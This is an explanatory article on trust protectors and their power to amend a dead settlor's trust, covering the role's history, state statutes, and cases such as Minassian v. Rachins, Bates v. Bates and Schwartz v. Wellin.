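# Trust Protectors and the Power to Amend a Dead Settlor's Instructions

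## What is a trust protector, and why would a settlor appoint one?

A trust protector is a person, other than the trustee, who holds powers over a trust, usually to change it or to check the people running it. The person who creates the trust, called the settlor, grants these powers in the trust document and can make them narrow or broad. Some protectors can only replace a trustee, while others can veto payments, move the trust to another country or rewrite some of its terms. Many of these trusts outlive their settlors, so a protector often has to act when nobody can ask the settlor what he or she would have wanted. Protectors are common in trusts in offshore centres such as Bermuda, and over the past forty years American families have also started using them in trusts at home.

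The title "trust protector" alone says very little about what its holder may do. Lords Briggs and Richards (2026), in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, a judgment of the Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, call it a useful label and "not a term of art". Judges have not yet worked out a set of duties that comes with the office, as they did long ago for trustees. Huber, in *Trust Protectors*, an overview for American estate lawyers, adds that a protector need not protect anything. To learn what a particular protector may do, one has to read the trust document. American lawyers also speak of trust advisers and trust directors, and Morley and Sitkoff (2018), in *Making Directed Trusts Work*, treat all these names as labels for someone who is not a trustee but holds a power that might otherwise belong to one.

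### How a trust works, and why its terms set hard

In a trust, one person owns property for another person's benefit. The settlor creates the trust by transferring money, shares, a house or other property to a trustee. The trustee becomes the legal owner but must manage the property for the beneficiary, who can go to court if the trustee does not. A trustee may be a relative, a lawyer or a company whose business is managing trusts.

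The settlor's instructions are in the trust document, which lawyers call a trust deed or trust instrument. It covers who benefits, when and on what conditions the trustee should pay them, how the trustee may invest, and who takes over if the trustee dies or resigns. Some settlors write strict rules, while others leave most decisions to the trustee and perhaps add a letter of wishes, a non-binding note about what they hope will happen.

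A settlor may keep the right to cancel the trust or change its terms while alive. That right usually ends at death because no one inherits it. The trust is then irrevocable, and the trustee must keep following the terms the settlor last signed. Some settlors give up the right much earlier because keeping control over the property can bring it back into their taxable estate.

The rigidity has a purpose. A father who leaves money in trust because his son gambles does not want the son, or a trustee the son has worn down, to change the terms after the father's death. But the rigidity also preserves instructions that no longer make sense.

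Suppose a grandmother dies in 1990, leaving a fund in trust for her newborn grandson. The trust document requires the trustee to pay him $2,000 a month for life from his twenty-first birthday, and nothing more. The instruction is sensible because it gives him a steady income and no lump sum to waste. But at nineteen he is severely injured in a car crash. He now depends on a public programme that pays for his care only while his income stays under a set limit, which $2,000 a month exceeds. From 2011 onwards, he loses care worth more than the payments he receives. The trustee can see this but still has to pay. The grandmother could easily have changed the instruction if she had lived.

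A special needs trust supports a disabled person without disqualifying that person from public benefits. *Trust Protectors* (Karisch, 2024) identifies changes in the eligibility rules as a key reason to appoint a protector for such a trust, because someone has to be able to amend it when the rules change.

### The other ways to change a fixed trust

Even without a protector, the trustee or the grandson could ask a court to modify the terms. Judges can generally do this when circumstances have changed in a way the settlor did not foresee. The grandson has a sympathetic case, but he would need lawyers, evidence and time.

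The beneficiaries could also try to agree on a change among themselves. English law lets adult beneficiaries end a trust if together they hold every interest in it. American courts have traditionally refused to allow changes that would defeat a material purpose of the settlor. A trust designed for several generations nearly always has beneficiaries who are children or not yet born, and they cannot agree to a change unless a court or a representative does so for them.

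A trustee with discretion to pay out capital may be able to pay the whole fund into a new trust with better terms. Lawyers call this decanting. The grandmother's trustee pays a fixed monthly sum and might have no such discretion. Sterk objects in *Trust Decanting* that trustees can use decanting to gain tax benefits and protection from creditors that settlors had been willing to do without.

Finally, the settlor may have given someone a power of appointment, which is a right to choose who within a certain group will receive trust property. The holder can often appoint the property to a new trust for the same person. The power works well for redirecting money, but it is an awkward way to fix an investment clause.

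These devices are hard to distinguish from a protector. In *Trust Protectors*, a podcast from the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel (ACTEC), the Alabama lawyer Nancy Hughes points out that drafters had long been giving trustees narrow powers to amend a trust for tax reasons, naming advisers on investments and distributions, and granting powers of appointment. She considers all of these techniques part of the protector concept, although lawyers had not used the name. *Trust protectors under current Florida law* presents decanting, powers of appointment and agreed modifications as options for drafters to consider instead of a protector or alongside one.

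### What a protector adds

A protector's clearest advantage is speed. Bove's *Solving the Mystery of the Trust Protector* describes changing a trust without one as expensive, slow, public and uncertain. It also depends on a trustee who is willing to start the process; otherwise, the beneficiaries have to bring the case themselves and pay for it. A protector with a suitable power can instead sign a written amendment. In the grandson's case, the protector could replace the fixed monthly payment with a discretion to pay for things the public programme does not cover before the first cheque went out, but only if the grandmother had granted a power that broad.

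Privacy is another reason to appoint a protector, because trust litigation can make a family's finances and quarrels public. The Privy Council heard the 2026 appeal in private to protect children and commercially sensitive information, but Briggs and Richards stress that it rarely agrees to do so. Huber suggests a protector for settlors who want to keep their trusts out of court. With powers close to a judge's, this protector could settle disputes between trustees and beneficiaries, correct mistakes in the document, interpret its terms and change the standard for distributions. Huber explains that the settlor often cannot keep these powers without a tax cost, and a trustee who held them would face conflicts of interest, which leaves either a court or a protector.

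A judge hears both sides and gives reasons, and a higher court can correct the judge's mistakes. The drawback of using a protector instead is that these safeguards may be missing unless the settlor has written them into the trust document.

A protector who knows the family can also supply knowledge that the trustee lacks. A settlor who creates a trust at home can choose a trustee who understands the relatives, perhaps an aunt or an old friend. Briggs and Richards observe that this is rarely possible offshore, because the settlor normally has no personal connection with the place and has to use a local trust company. Albrecht (2023) makes a similar point about domestic directed trusts in Iowa and South Dakota, where a settlor can give certain decisions to people who know the beneficiaries especially well. This knowledge matters a good deal for a clause such as "pay for her education if she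 is serious about it", because a stranger would have to guess whether she is.

Trustees are often glad to have a protector. In the ACTEC podcast, David Diamond, who works for a corporate trustee, lists powers that trustees might prefer not to hold, including the power to move the trust to another jurisdiction, to hire and fire advisers, and to set their pay. A company worried about liability would rather let someone else make those decisions.

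Huber thinks most trusts do not need a protector. Choosing investments, making distributions and balancing the interests of current and future beneficiaries are ordinary work for a trustee, governed by settled law that a court can enforce. A protector is one more person who may make mistakes, fall ill or stop responding. Hughes advises settlors of long trusts to provide for a line of successors, since a friend of the settlor's own age is unlikely to live long enough to help the great-grandchildren.

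### Fiduciary powers and personal powers

Two protectors with identically worded powers may have very different freedom in using them, depending on whether each power is fiduciary or personal.

The holder of a fiduciary power must use it loyally and for others. A trustee's powers are the standard example. The holder must seriously consider whether to use the power, look at the relevant facts and keep private interests out of the decision. A court supervises the holder and can set aside a disloyal decision, and a beneficiary who has lost money through a breach may be able to recover it from the holder.

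The holder of a personal power may use it as he or she likes, so long as the act stays within the power's terms and purpose. According to Bove, a protector with such a power would never have to think about using it, and could ignore a beneficiary's proof that the trustee was breaching its duties. The protector could also act on a whim, or even in retaliation.

In Huber's example, a settlor names a friend, Jordan, as protector, with power to add or eliminate beneficiaries from among the settlor's descendants. If the power is personal, Jordan can follow his own inclination, and could presumably remove a grandson he dislikes. If it is fiduciary, he needs a reason connected with the interests he is there to serve. He may not replace the settlor's family with his own in either case. Lawyers call that a fraud on a power, though it need not involve deceit. It breaches what English lawyers call the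 proper purpose rule, under which a person misuses a power by using it for a purpose other than the one it was given for, even if the wording of the document allows the act.

The trust document may say which kind of power a protector has. Where it does not, Huber infers the answer from how the settlor filled the role. A settlor who names a particular person may well be relying on that person's own judgment, including their whims. A settlor who creates an office of protector, which strangers will eventually hold, is much less likely to have intended this, because few people would give an unknown successor the freedom to be capricious.

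Bove doubts that personal powers make sense for protectors at all. He argues that no settlor who understood the arrangement would agree to it, and that lawyers developed the idea solely to shield people from liability so that they would accept the job. This is too sweeping to apply to every power. Hughes deliberately uses both personal and fiduciary powers. She likes to give one unrelated person a non-fiduciary power to appoint property to a class of people, and a different person broad fiduciary powers to direct the trustee, so that the trustee feels comfortable taking the directions. Diamond usually sees protectors act as fiduciaries but makes an exception for adding or deleting a beneficiary, because it is hard to be loyal to someone you are cutting out. It is therefore safer to ask whether each power is fiduciary than whether the protector is a fiduciary. Legislatures have adopted conflicting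 presumptions for documents that do not specify.

### From advisers to protectors

Morley and Sitkoff recount that trust law developed for centuries on the assumption that the trustee would hold all the power to administer a trust. Settlors began to depart from that assumption long before anyone spoke of protectors. American trusts often named an adviser who could tell the trustee how to invest or when to sell the family business. A 1965 *Harvard Law Review* article defined a trust adviser as a person with power to control a trustee in the exercise of some or all of the trustee's powers. Britain had similar arrangements. Briggs and Richards cite a 1949 tax case, *Vestey's Executors*, as an example of a trust in which people who were not trustees held fiduciary powers to direct or control the trustees.

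Bove relies on this history to dispute the usual story that protectors began offshore. He points to hundreds of reported cases about advisers, going back nearly a century, and says that only the name is new. He is right that the basic structure, an outsider with power over a trustee, is old. But he sets aside "the usual variation of powers", which is a large part of what makes protectors interesting. The older advisers typically took over part of the trustee's own work, above all investment. Protectors more often hold powers that trustees don't normally have, such as the power to change the beneficiaries or the governing law. The official comment to the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many American states have enacted, likewise associates the word "protector" with offshore practice and with greater powers, sometimes including a power to amend or terminate the trust.

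That stronger version of the role did spread from offshore. Briggs and Richards report that practitioners and commentators agree that protectors have been common in offshore trusts since the mid to late 1980s. Huber writes that in those years Americans were creating foreign trusts to put assets beyond the reach of future creditors, which meant handing their property to a professional trustee they did not know, often in a country they did not know. Naming a friend or the family lawyer as protector, with power to replace the trustee or move the trust elsewhere, made this easier to accept. According to slides from a 2012 webinar, *Trust Protectors in Estate Planning*, clients could take comfort in feeling that they had indirect control of money thousands of miles away. Offshore legislators helped too. In an amending act of 1989, the Cook Islands, a small Pacific jurisdiction that competes for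 this business, relieved protectors of liability as fiduciaries.

The family in the 2026 Privy Council case, whose name the court has kept secret, moved offshore in much the same way. Its trusts dated back to the 1950s. In 1989 and 1990, companies resident in Bermuda, which the beneficiaries in England hardly knew, replaced the English trustees of many of the trusts. By early 1991 the family and its advisers were considering protectors. Over the next few years, in a scheme called Operation Protector, the trustees used their own discretionary powers to add protector clauses to all but one of the existing trusts. The protectors are two companies incorporated in Jersey, so a protector is not always an old family friend.

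In the United States, state legislatures laid the groundwork. Delaware enacted the first directed trust statute in 1986, according to Karisch, and most states have followed. In a directed trust, the trustee must follow someone else's instructions on certain matters, and a statute gives trustees some assurance about their own liability when they do so. Legislators had commercial reasons for passing these laws. Wilmington Trust's *The Evolution and Challenges of the Trust Industry* describes how, from the mid-1980s, states used favourable trust laws to attract trust business. Wilmington Trust is a trust company and participates in that market.

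In the same competition, many states repealed the rule against perpetuities, the old common-law rule that limited how long a settlor could tie up property to very roughly a century. Federal tax law gave families a reason to create longer trusts. In 1986 Congress reintroduced a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but with an exemption. Property that a settlor places in trust within the exemption can benefit one generation after another without further transfer tax for as long as the trust lasts. Lawyers call such trusts dynasty trusts, and some states now let them run for centuries or forever.

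The grandmother failed to foresee something nineteen years away, and longer trusts make that problem much worse. Terms written for two hundred years must suit people, tax codes and perhaps countries that do not yet exist. Bressler's *Trust Protectors Explained* (2023), a law firm's guide for financial advisers, says that clients may hesitate to commit to terms that could govern for generations, and recommends a protector to ease that worry. Ausness's *When Is a Trust Protector a Fiduciary?* (2014) attributes the growing popularity of protectors over the previous twenty years largely to the flexibility they give, especially in long-term trusts. It seems that offshore trusts made protectors familiar, and dynasty trusts gave American settlors a reason to use them at home.

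States have continued to pass statutes covering trust protectors. In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved the Uniform Directed Trust Act. The Act covers most protectors under the term "trust director". That same year, Huber listed eleven states with no statute on protectors or advisers, including Iowa and Utah. Iowa has since passed the directed trust provisions that Albrecht discusses, and Utah has adopted the Uniform Act. Krooks, in *Trust Protectors*, counts at least 38 states whose statutes now use the term protector, director, adviser or something similar. Lee (2018), in *Evolution of the Modern International Trust*, finds widespread use of protectors in Hong Kong and says that most trust jurisdictions worldwide share the development. However, Briggs and Richards note that trusts based in the United Kingdom rarely have a protector of the offshore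 kind.

### How common are protectors?

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of trusts that have a protector. Trusts are private documents, which makes them hard for outsiders to count, as Hofri-Winogradow (2016) explains in *Contract, Trust and Corporation*. American trustees file tax returns, and banks report their trust holdings to regulators, but neither set of filings covers the trusts' terms. Researchers who study companies can read thousands of contracts in the Securities and Exchange Commission's files, but nothing comparable exists for trusts.

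Hofri-Winogradow tried to fill the gap with a survey. Between November 2014 and April 2015 he emailed the members of three professional bodies and received 409 usable responses from 82 jurisdictions. Respondents estimated, on average, that 71.1% of family trusts and similar gifts in trust contain a clause excusing the trustee from some liability. He also found that trusts drafted to last more than a century are fairly common, though he expects many of them to end sooner. He is less precise about protectors. He writes that settlors now "frequently" keep powers to veto trustees' decisions or replace trustees, or give those powers to a protector, but he gives no percentage. Any percentage from the survey would have been an average of estimates by practitioners who chose to respond.

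Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes the appointment of protectors and advisers as "much more prevalent" in Texas than before, but it also gives no number. The count of 38 states shows where legislators have dealt with the role, not how many families use it. Court records are also of limited help, because a family whose protector does the job without dispute has no reason to go to court. According to the ACTEC podcast, about two dozen American cases between 2016 and 2021 specifically referred to protectors.

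## Can a protector rewrite the terms after the settlor has died?

A protector can rewrite a dead settlor's trust if the settlor wrote that power into the document and local law allows someone other than a trustee to hold it. Most American states allow this. How much the protector may change depends mainly on how much power the settlor granted.

The mildest power covers tax and administration. If Congress abolishes an exemption that a trust relies on, the protector can rewrite the affected clause while preserving the settlor's aims. A settlor may also let the protector correct drafting errors or clarify ambiguous wording. This power can be more than clerical, because the meaning of an ambiguous clause can decide who wins a lawsuit. The strongest power covers the beneficiaries' interests. A protector who can cut a daughter's share from a half to a tenth can change the very decision that the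 settlor created the trust to carry out.

### What the statutes list

State statutes mostly list powers that a settlor may grant and leave the settlor to grant them. In his 2024 survey, Krooks counted from four powers in Alaska's list to sixteen in Iowa's, and found no statute that presents its list as complete. Two current statutes fall just outside that range, with three powers in the Texas Legislature's *Property Code* and seventeen in the South Dakota Legislature's *Powers and discretions of trust protector*. Pennsylvania's list, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, has thirteen powers and is the newest of the three. It took effect on 14 October 2024, according to Appel and Jones in *Pennsylvania's Uniform Directed Trust Act Creates New Flexibility in Trust Administration*.

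| Change | Texas | South Dakota | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax terms | Amend to achieve favourable tax status | Amend for the same reason, or to respond to changes in tax or state law | Not listed |
| Administrative terms | Amend to make administration more efficient | Amend to take advantage of laws on administration or distribution | Limit or modify the trustee's powers |
| Unclear wording | Not listed | Interpret it, if the trustee asks | Ask a court to interpret it |
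| Size of a beneficiary's interest | Not listed | Increase or decrease it | Increase, decrease or otherwise modify it |
| New beneficiaries | Not listed | Add them from a class identified in the document | Not listed |
| Ending the trust | Not listed | Terminate it | Terminate it and direct where the property goes |

Texas does not limit a protector to the powers listed in its statute. A protector there has "all the power and authority granted to the protector by the trust terms", and Karisch describes the three statutory examples as non-exclusive. A Texas settlor could presumably let a protector change the children's shares, but the drafter would have to spell out that power without any statutory wording to rely on.

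South Dakota makes the drafter's job much easier. Counsel Stack's *Powers of trust protector incorporated by reference in will or trust instrument* (2026) reproduces the statutory section that lets a trust document adopt any or all of the listed powers by referring to them, as they stood on the day the settlor signed. But a settlor who never looks up the statute could use a single sentence to give a protector power over every beneficiary's interest.

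Pennsylvania uses the word "protector" only for someone with an express power to modify the terms. The state's list of protector powers includes converting an ordinary trust into a special needs trust. The injured grandson needed this conversion when his fixed monthly payments caused him to lose his public benefits. The protector must notify the trustees and the main beneficiaries in writing after using a power, unless the settlor has explicitly ruled this out.

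Krooks names twelve states whose lists of protector powers include raising or lowering a beneficiary's interest, and Pennsylvania's list does too. But Pennsylvania, Texas and South Dakota do not list a power to amend a trust to correct a drafting error or remove an ambiguity. A settlor who wants a protector to do that has to write the power into the trust document.

### The dispute over one word

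Zaven Minassian gave his trust's protector the power to amend it. His family's dispute led to the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's 2014 decision in *Paula Minassian v. Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian*, which lawyers usually cite as *Minassian v. Rachins*.

Zaven created his trust in 1999 and restated it in 2008. While he lived, he and his wife Paula were the only trustees, and the trust's main purpose was to take care of them. He died in 2010, when the federal estate tax was not in effect, so under the trust document the remaining property went into one fund, called the Family Trust.

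Paula was now trustee of a fund that existed largely for her benefit. She could pay herself income or capital for her health, education and maintenance, at her "sole and absolute discretion". Zaven had added that preserving the capital mattered less to him than providing for her. According to *Trust protectors under current Florida law*, whatever remained at her death would go to his children from an earlier marriage.

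The children, Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian, sued Paula, alleging that she was mismanaging the trust and breaching her duties as trustee. They wanted her to account for the money and make good any losses.

Paula replied that the children had no right to sue because they were not beneficiaries of the Family Trust. Article 10 ended that trust at her death, and she argued that new trusts for the children would begin only then, so they had no interest in the trust she was running. The children relied on Article 12, which divided the remaining property into "a separate trust share" for each of them. They took this to mean that each would receive a share of the existing trust, which would make them beneficiaries already.

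The trial court refused to dismiss the case because it thought the wording was unclear and did not want to turn the children away on that basis.

### The widow appoints a protector

After losing that motion, Paula turned to Article 16, which allowed her to appoint a protector after Zaven's death. The protector could amend the trust to "correct ambiguities that might otherwise require court construction", or to correct a drafting error that the protector determined had defeated Zaven's intent.

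Before amending the trust, the protector had to determine what Zaven intended and consider the interests of current and future beneficiaries as a whole. The amendment then had to either benefit the beneficiaries as a group, even if it left some of them worse off, or further Zaven's "probable wishes in an appropriate way". A decision within these powers would bind everyone.

Paula appointed the lawyer who had drafted the trust. The same court's later decision in the dispute, *Rebecca Rachins and Richard Minassian v. Paula M. Minassian* (2018), identifies him as William Andersen of the Andersen law firm.

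Andersen rewrote Article 12. Its first section, "Creation of Separate Shares", had divided the property into a trust share for each child. Andersen retitled it "Creation of a Trust With Separate Shares". Under the new text, any property left when Paula died and the Family Trust ended would go to "a new trust to be created upon the death of" Paula, with a separate share for each child.

The amendment could help Paula in the lawsuit, though it did not change how much she could pay herself or who would receive the rest. If the children's interest belonged to a trust that did not yet exist, she could renew her argument that they had no right to question how she ran the present one. By the time their trust was created, there might be no assets left to dispute.

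### Why the trial court struck the amendment

The children challenged the amendment, and both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The trial court ruled for the children, holding that the amendment met neither of Zaven's alternative conditions. It did not benefit the beneficiaries as a group, because it would let Paula do as she wished without accounting to the children every year. It also did not further Zaven's probable wishes, because he had clearly meant his children to share in whatever remained of the Family Trust.

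The court reached this view from the document alone, without relying on Andersen's testimony. Article 12 created "shares", but elsewhere in the same article Zaven had provided for a separate trust if a child's share passed down by inheritance, so he evidently knew how to create a new trust when he wanted one. The trustee could also buy insurance on Paula's life as an investment for the Family Trust, and the court saw no need for that if the Family Trust ended when she died. It added that if Andersen wanted to correct a drafting error, he should have amended the sentence in Article 10 that ended the Family Trust.

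This ruling is in tension with the earlier one. The trial court had let the children's case continue because the wording was unclear. It now found the meaning clear, which left Andersen no ambiguity to correct.

### The children's two legal arguments

On appeal, the children also argued that Florida law did not allow the protector clause. If they were right, the amendment would fail regardless of what Article 12 meant.

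They first relied on an old common-law rule that a trustee may not delegate discretionary powers. The rule makes sense as protection for the settlor. A man who appoints his sister as trustee because he trusts her judgment has not agreed to let her accountant decide which of his children gets money.

The Court of Appeal replied that Paula had not delegated anything as trustee, because Zaven had given the protector the power to amend, for specific reasons. In any case, Florida's trust code overrides the common law where the two conflict. The section then in force, *Powers to direct* (2008), expressly allowed a settlor to give a trustee "or other person" a power to direct the modification of a trust. Florida had copied that wording from section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code.

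The court's answer seems right, although its description of Zaven as delegating his own power to modify the trust is a little odd. Paula could appoint a protector only after Zaven's death, when he no longer had any power to delegate. It is simpler to say that the trust document created the protector's power, just as it created the trustee's. The children did have a related grievance, since the trustee they were suing had chosen the protector, but the rule against delegation could not address that.

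The children also argued that the code's own procedures were the only ways to modify a trust. Those procedures include applying to a court and, in some cases, agreeing to a change without one. The code also prevents a settlor from removing the ability to modify a trust by agreement under the relevant section. The children inferred that a settlor could not add another method, such as amendment by a protector.

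The court rejected this argument because it would have left the section on powers to direct without any effect. Judges should read a statute in a way that gives each part some effect, and they could easily do so here by treating the modification procedures as non-exclusive. The rule the children cited also supports this reading. It stops a settlor from removing one method of modification, but a protector clause keeps that method and adds another.

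Florida has since replaced the section that the court applied. The replacement, in the Florida Senate's *Florida Trust Code* (2026), governs decisions made on or after 1 July 2021, even under older trusts, and expressly includes "a power to amend a trust instrument" among the powers that a non-trustee may hold. However, unless the settlor provides otherwise, a power to choose who receives trust property is a power of appointment, and the new provisions on directed trusts do not cover it.

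### Why the appeal court upheld it

After upholding the clause, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether there was an ambiguity to correct. It read the document afresh and found conflicting provisions. Article 10 ended the Family Trust at Paula's death. In Article 11, Zaven wrote that he did not want "a Common Trust" for his beneficiaries. Article 12 gave the children "shares" without making clear whether a share was a new trust.

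Other passages favoured Andersen's reading. The protector clause referred to "any trust created in this agreement", and the provisions on trustees mentioned the beneficiaries' "Separate Trusts". The court did not see the life insurance as a problem for this reading either, because a trustee might buy it to cover Paula's last expenses, or as an investment whose proceeds would eventually help fund the children's trusts.

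Once the court had found the document ambiguous, it could consider outside evidence, which came from Andersen. He had discussed the plan with Zaven once in person and once by telephone. According to Andersen, the couple's lives revolved around horse racing and legal gambling, and Zaven wanted Paula to be able to keep living that way. The children would have a separate trust only if she had not used up the money. Zaven had spoken disparagingly of his daughter and had not seen her in years. Andersen also said that Zaven had expected this kind of challenge from the children.

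The court concluded that Zaven had probably chosen separate trusts to stop the children from challenging Paula's spending. The amendment might disadvantage them, but the court found it sufficient that the change corrected an ambiguity in a way that furthered his probable wishes. The judges also thought that Zaven had wanted a protector to resolve unclear wording, so giving the job to a court would defeat his intent. They ordered the trial court to treat the amendment as valid.

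However, the judges checked for an ambiguity themselves rather than let Andersen decide whether he had the power to act, even though the clause made his decisions "binding and conclusive on all persons". If they had found none, he would have had to rely on his power over drafting errors. That part of the clause gave him more latitude, but the court never had to decide how much.

### The drafter as protector and witness

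In *New Florida "Trust Protector" Case Shows How the Idea Can Work*, the Arizona law firm Fleming & Curti welcomed the decision, and there is a good case for that view. Zaven had asked for a protector to deal with problems like this one, and Andersen knew more about the plan than any judge could learn from the word "share". No one contradicted his account. Otherwise, a judge would have had to guess what Zaven meant, even though Andersen, who had written down Zaven's instructions, was available to explain them.

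But without a protector clause, a court could have heard the same explanation from Andersen as a witness, and a judge would have decided how far to believe him. Under the clause, Andersen gave the main evidence about Zaven's intent and also made the decision that depended on it.

Andersen also had reasons to prefer one answer. If "share" was a drafting mistake, it was his own, and a valid amendment would cure it. Paula had appointed Andersen only after losing an argument about the wording he then changed, and a lawyer from his firm represented her in the appeal. No one contradicted his account, but Zaven, who was best placed to do so, was dead. Andersen testified that his firm always recommended separate trusts, which is decent evidence of what he would have suggested but weaker evidence of what Zaven understood or wanted.

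Andersen may well have been right about Zaven, but the judges did not discuss these conflicts in their opinion, or whether helping a trustee defeat a lawsuit was a proper purpose for the power. They rejected the children's "other arguments" in a single sentence without listing them, so a reader cannot tell whether the children objected on these grounds. *Minassian* is good authority that a Florida protector may amend a trust during a lawsuit, even to one side's disadvantage, but much weaker authority that a protector with such conflicts may do so.

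In *Trust Protector's Amendment Challenged By Beneficiaries* (2021), Fleming & Curti were more cautious about *Bates v. Bates*, a later case from their own state in which the drafting lawyer was again the protector. Austin Bates had Parkinson's disease and worried that the women in his life would press him to change his estate plan. In 2016 his lawyer, Paul Deloughery, drafted an irrevocable trust for him. After Bates's death, the trust was to give 45% of the property to the wife he was divorcing, 45% to his three daughters and 10% to his girlfriend Lindi, whom he soon married.

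In May 2017 Deloughery replaced that division. The whole fund would stay in trust for Lindi's lifetime, with payments to her at the trustee's discretion, and whatever remained would go to the daughters and to Lindi's sons. The former wife and the daughters alleged that Lindi had unduly influenced Bates, who had then asked Deloughery for the change. The trial court rejected the claim because Deloughery, not Bates, had made the amendment.

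The Arizona Court of Appeals revived the case in May 2021 by two votes to one. The majority held that the protector's signature would not shield Lindi if the family could prove its allegations, including that Deloughery had followed instructions without exercising any judgment of his own. The dissenting judge would have required an allegation that Lindi had unduly influenced Deloughery himself.

Bates was alive when his protector acted, so the case does not directly answer the question in *Minassian*. But the court in Bates's case examined who had really caused the amendment, which the Florida judges did not do. Fleming & Curti still sometimes name themselves as protectors for their clients. They recommend giving any protector specific directions and some limits, and they do not think every protector should be able to change the beneficiaries.

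### The children could sue after all

Andersen's amendment survived, but when the case returned to the trial court, the children filed a new fourteen-count complaint. They alleged, among other things, that Paula had dissipated trust money because of a gambling problem, and they added Andersen and his firm as defendants. Andersen died, apparently before they had served him.

The new Article 12 had its intended effect at first. The trial court held that the children were not beneficiaries of the trust as Andersen had amended it, and dismissed all their remaining claims against Paula.

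In July 2018 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It accepted that the amendment was valid and considered whether the children were "qualified beneficiaries" under the statute. A qualified beneficiary is a living person with a close enough interest in a trust to receive certain legal protections. The definition includes anyone who would receive trust property if the trust ended today in accordance with its terms. The Family Trust would end at Paula's death, and if she died that day, the remaining property would pass to a new trust for the children. They therefore qualified, even though the money would reach them through a second trust.

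In 2014 the court had treated Zaven's wish to keep the children from challenging Paula as a reason to uphold the amendment. It now held that they could challenge her despite that wish. The two decisions are compatible. Zaven could choose to have one trust end and another begin, and his protector could clarify that choice. But the statute determined who was a beneficiary of the first trust, regardless of what the children's interest was called. In Florida, a settlor generally cannot remove a trustee's duty to account to qualified beneficiaries, so a protector should not be able to remove it by amendment either.

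The children had also pointed out that if they were not beneficiaries, Paula would have been both the sole trustee and the sole beneficiary of the Family Trust when it began. Florida law does not recognise a trust in that form, so her argument that the children were not beneficiaries might have left her without a Family Trust. The court did not need to decide this point.

The court held that Paula's power to draw on the capital, however broadly Zaven had worded it, had implied limits that protected the people who would take what was left. It did not decide whether she had misspent anything. Eight years after Zaven's death, it sent the case back to the trial court so that his children could try to show that she had exceeded those limits.

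## What limits a protector's power to amend?

A protector's amendment can fail even when the settlor granted the power in very wide words. A court asked to strike one down would look at four things, roughly in this order:

1. Do the words of the power cover the change?
2. Did the protector follow the steps that the trust document requires?
3. Did the protector make the change for a purpose that the power was meant to serve?
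4. Did the protector gain from it?

A judge who finds that the words don't cover the change need not examine anyone's motives. The list adapts one from the Privy Council's decision in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), an appeal from Bermuda. For any fiduciary power, the Privy Council would check whether the act fell within the power's express and implied terms, whether the holder thought about it adequately, and whether the purpose was proper. Private gain is often evidence of an improper purpose, but it also needs separate attention because a fiduciary must keep private interests out of the decision.

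### The words of the power

Judges read a trust document much as they read a contract, except that they look for the intention of one person, the settlor. A power to correct ambiguities, like the one in *Minassian*, clearly applies only if the document is ambiguous. It is harder to decide what a general power to amend covers when another clause seems to restrict it.

That problem arose in *Schwartz v. Wellin et al* (2014), a case in the US District Court for the District of South Carolina. Keith Wellin created an irrevocable trust in 2009 under South Dakota law, with his three children as trustees and named beneficiaries. On 20 November 2013 he appointed a lawyer, Lester Schwartz, as protector. The same day, Schwartz replaced the trust's corporate trustee and rewrote several clauses. One new clause let the protector represent the trust in lawsuits where a trustee was also personally involved.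 Another made the protector much harder to remove.

In December the children liquidated a partnership whose assets included 896 Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway. They set aside about $50 million to repay a debt to their father and divided the remaining $95 million among themselves. They said the trust would otherwise have faced a $40 million tax liability. Schwartz sued them, alleging that they had defeated the trust's purpose of providing for Keith's grandchildren as well as his children.

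Judge David Norton ruled against Schwartz in April 2014 for two reasons. The first was that Schwartz was not a "real party in interest", meaning someone with the right to enforce the claim and a real stake in the result. South Dakota's rule lists trustees but not protectors, and Schwartz had not shown that the children's conduct had injured him personally. His new litigation clause could not make him a real party in interest, because courts, not private parties, decide who qualifies.

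The judge also held the litigation clause invalid. The trust document let the protector give up powers or "modify to a lesser extent" any of them, which the judge took to mean that a protector could not expand his own powers.

In December 2014 the District Court withdrew its ruling on the clause, which had not been necessary to decide the case, but kept its ruling that Schwartz could not sue. Two months later Norton had to decide whether the new removal clause was valid. The original clause let the children remove and replace the protector if Keith was dead or disabled. Schwartz's version made them wait until Keith's death or 20 November 2018, whichever was later. Even then, at most once every five years, they could only ask for a committee of three outside lawyers to consider the matter.

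The children again argued that a protector could not increase his own power. This time the District Court disagreed. The document gave the protector a broad power to amend administrative provisions, and the children accepted that the removal clause was administrative. The clause about reducing powers contained no limiting words and had a separate use in tax planning. When Keith wanted to restrict the protector, he wrote that the protector "has no authority" to do something. Keith had also kept the right to remove Schwartz but did not use it in the ten months before he died.

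The second ruling interprets the document more convincingly than the first, but one of its supporting points is weak. Norton reasoned that Schwartz's change was not irrevocable because Schwartz could always amend the clause again. That was true when Schwartz signed it, but the power to amend lasted only for Keith's lifetime, and Keith had died about five months before the ruling. The parties had agreed that the motion depended on the extent of Schwartz's powers, so the judge never had to consider why Schwartz wanted to be harder to remove.

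### The required steps

A settlor may require the protector to sign a formal deed, notify the trustee or obtain someone's consent. These rules give other people a chance to find out about a change and object to it.

The Wellin children first tried to remove Schwartz on 29 April 2014, when Keith was still alive, but they did not name a new protector until 18 July. The trust document required that there "shall always be a Trust Protector", and in October 2014 the District Court held that the gap of nearly three months made the removal invalid. Schwartz had therefore still been protector on 2 May, when he appointed Larry McDevitt as a trustee. McDevitt, unlike Schwartz, was entitled to sue for the trust, so he took over as plaintiff and the case against the children continued.

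A fiduciary must also give the decision adequate thought. A protector who signs whatever the family's lawyer sends may satisfy every formality and still breach this duty. Austin Bates's family made this kind of complaint about his protector.

### Fraud on a power

An amendment can comply with the wording of the power and the required formalities and still fail under the proper purpose rule, which English judges developed over centuries under the name "fraud on a power".

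Suppose a man leaves his estate in trust and lets his widow choose which of his children will receive it. She gives everything to one son, who has promised to pass half of it to her new partner. Her choice follows the wording of the trust, since the son is one of the people she may choose, but she is using the power to benefit her partner, whom her husband never included.

The widow has misused the power even if she sincerely believes that her partner deserves the money. Because the rule applies even to people who act honestly, the Privy Council thinks there is much to be said for dropping its old name. Lord Sumption had earlier explained that breaking the rule is an abuse of the power, whereas going beyond a limit in the wording exceeds it.

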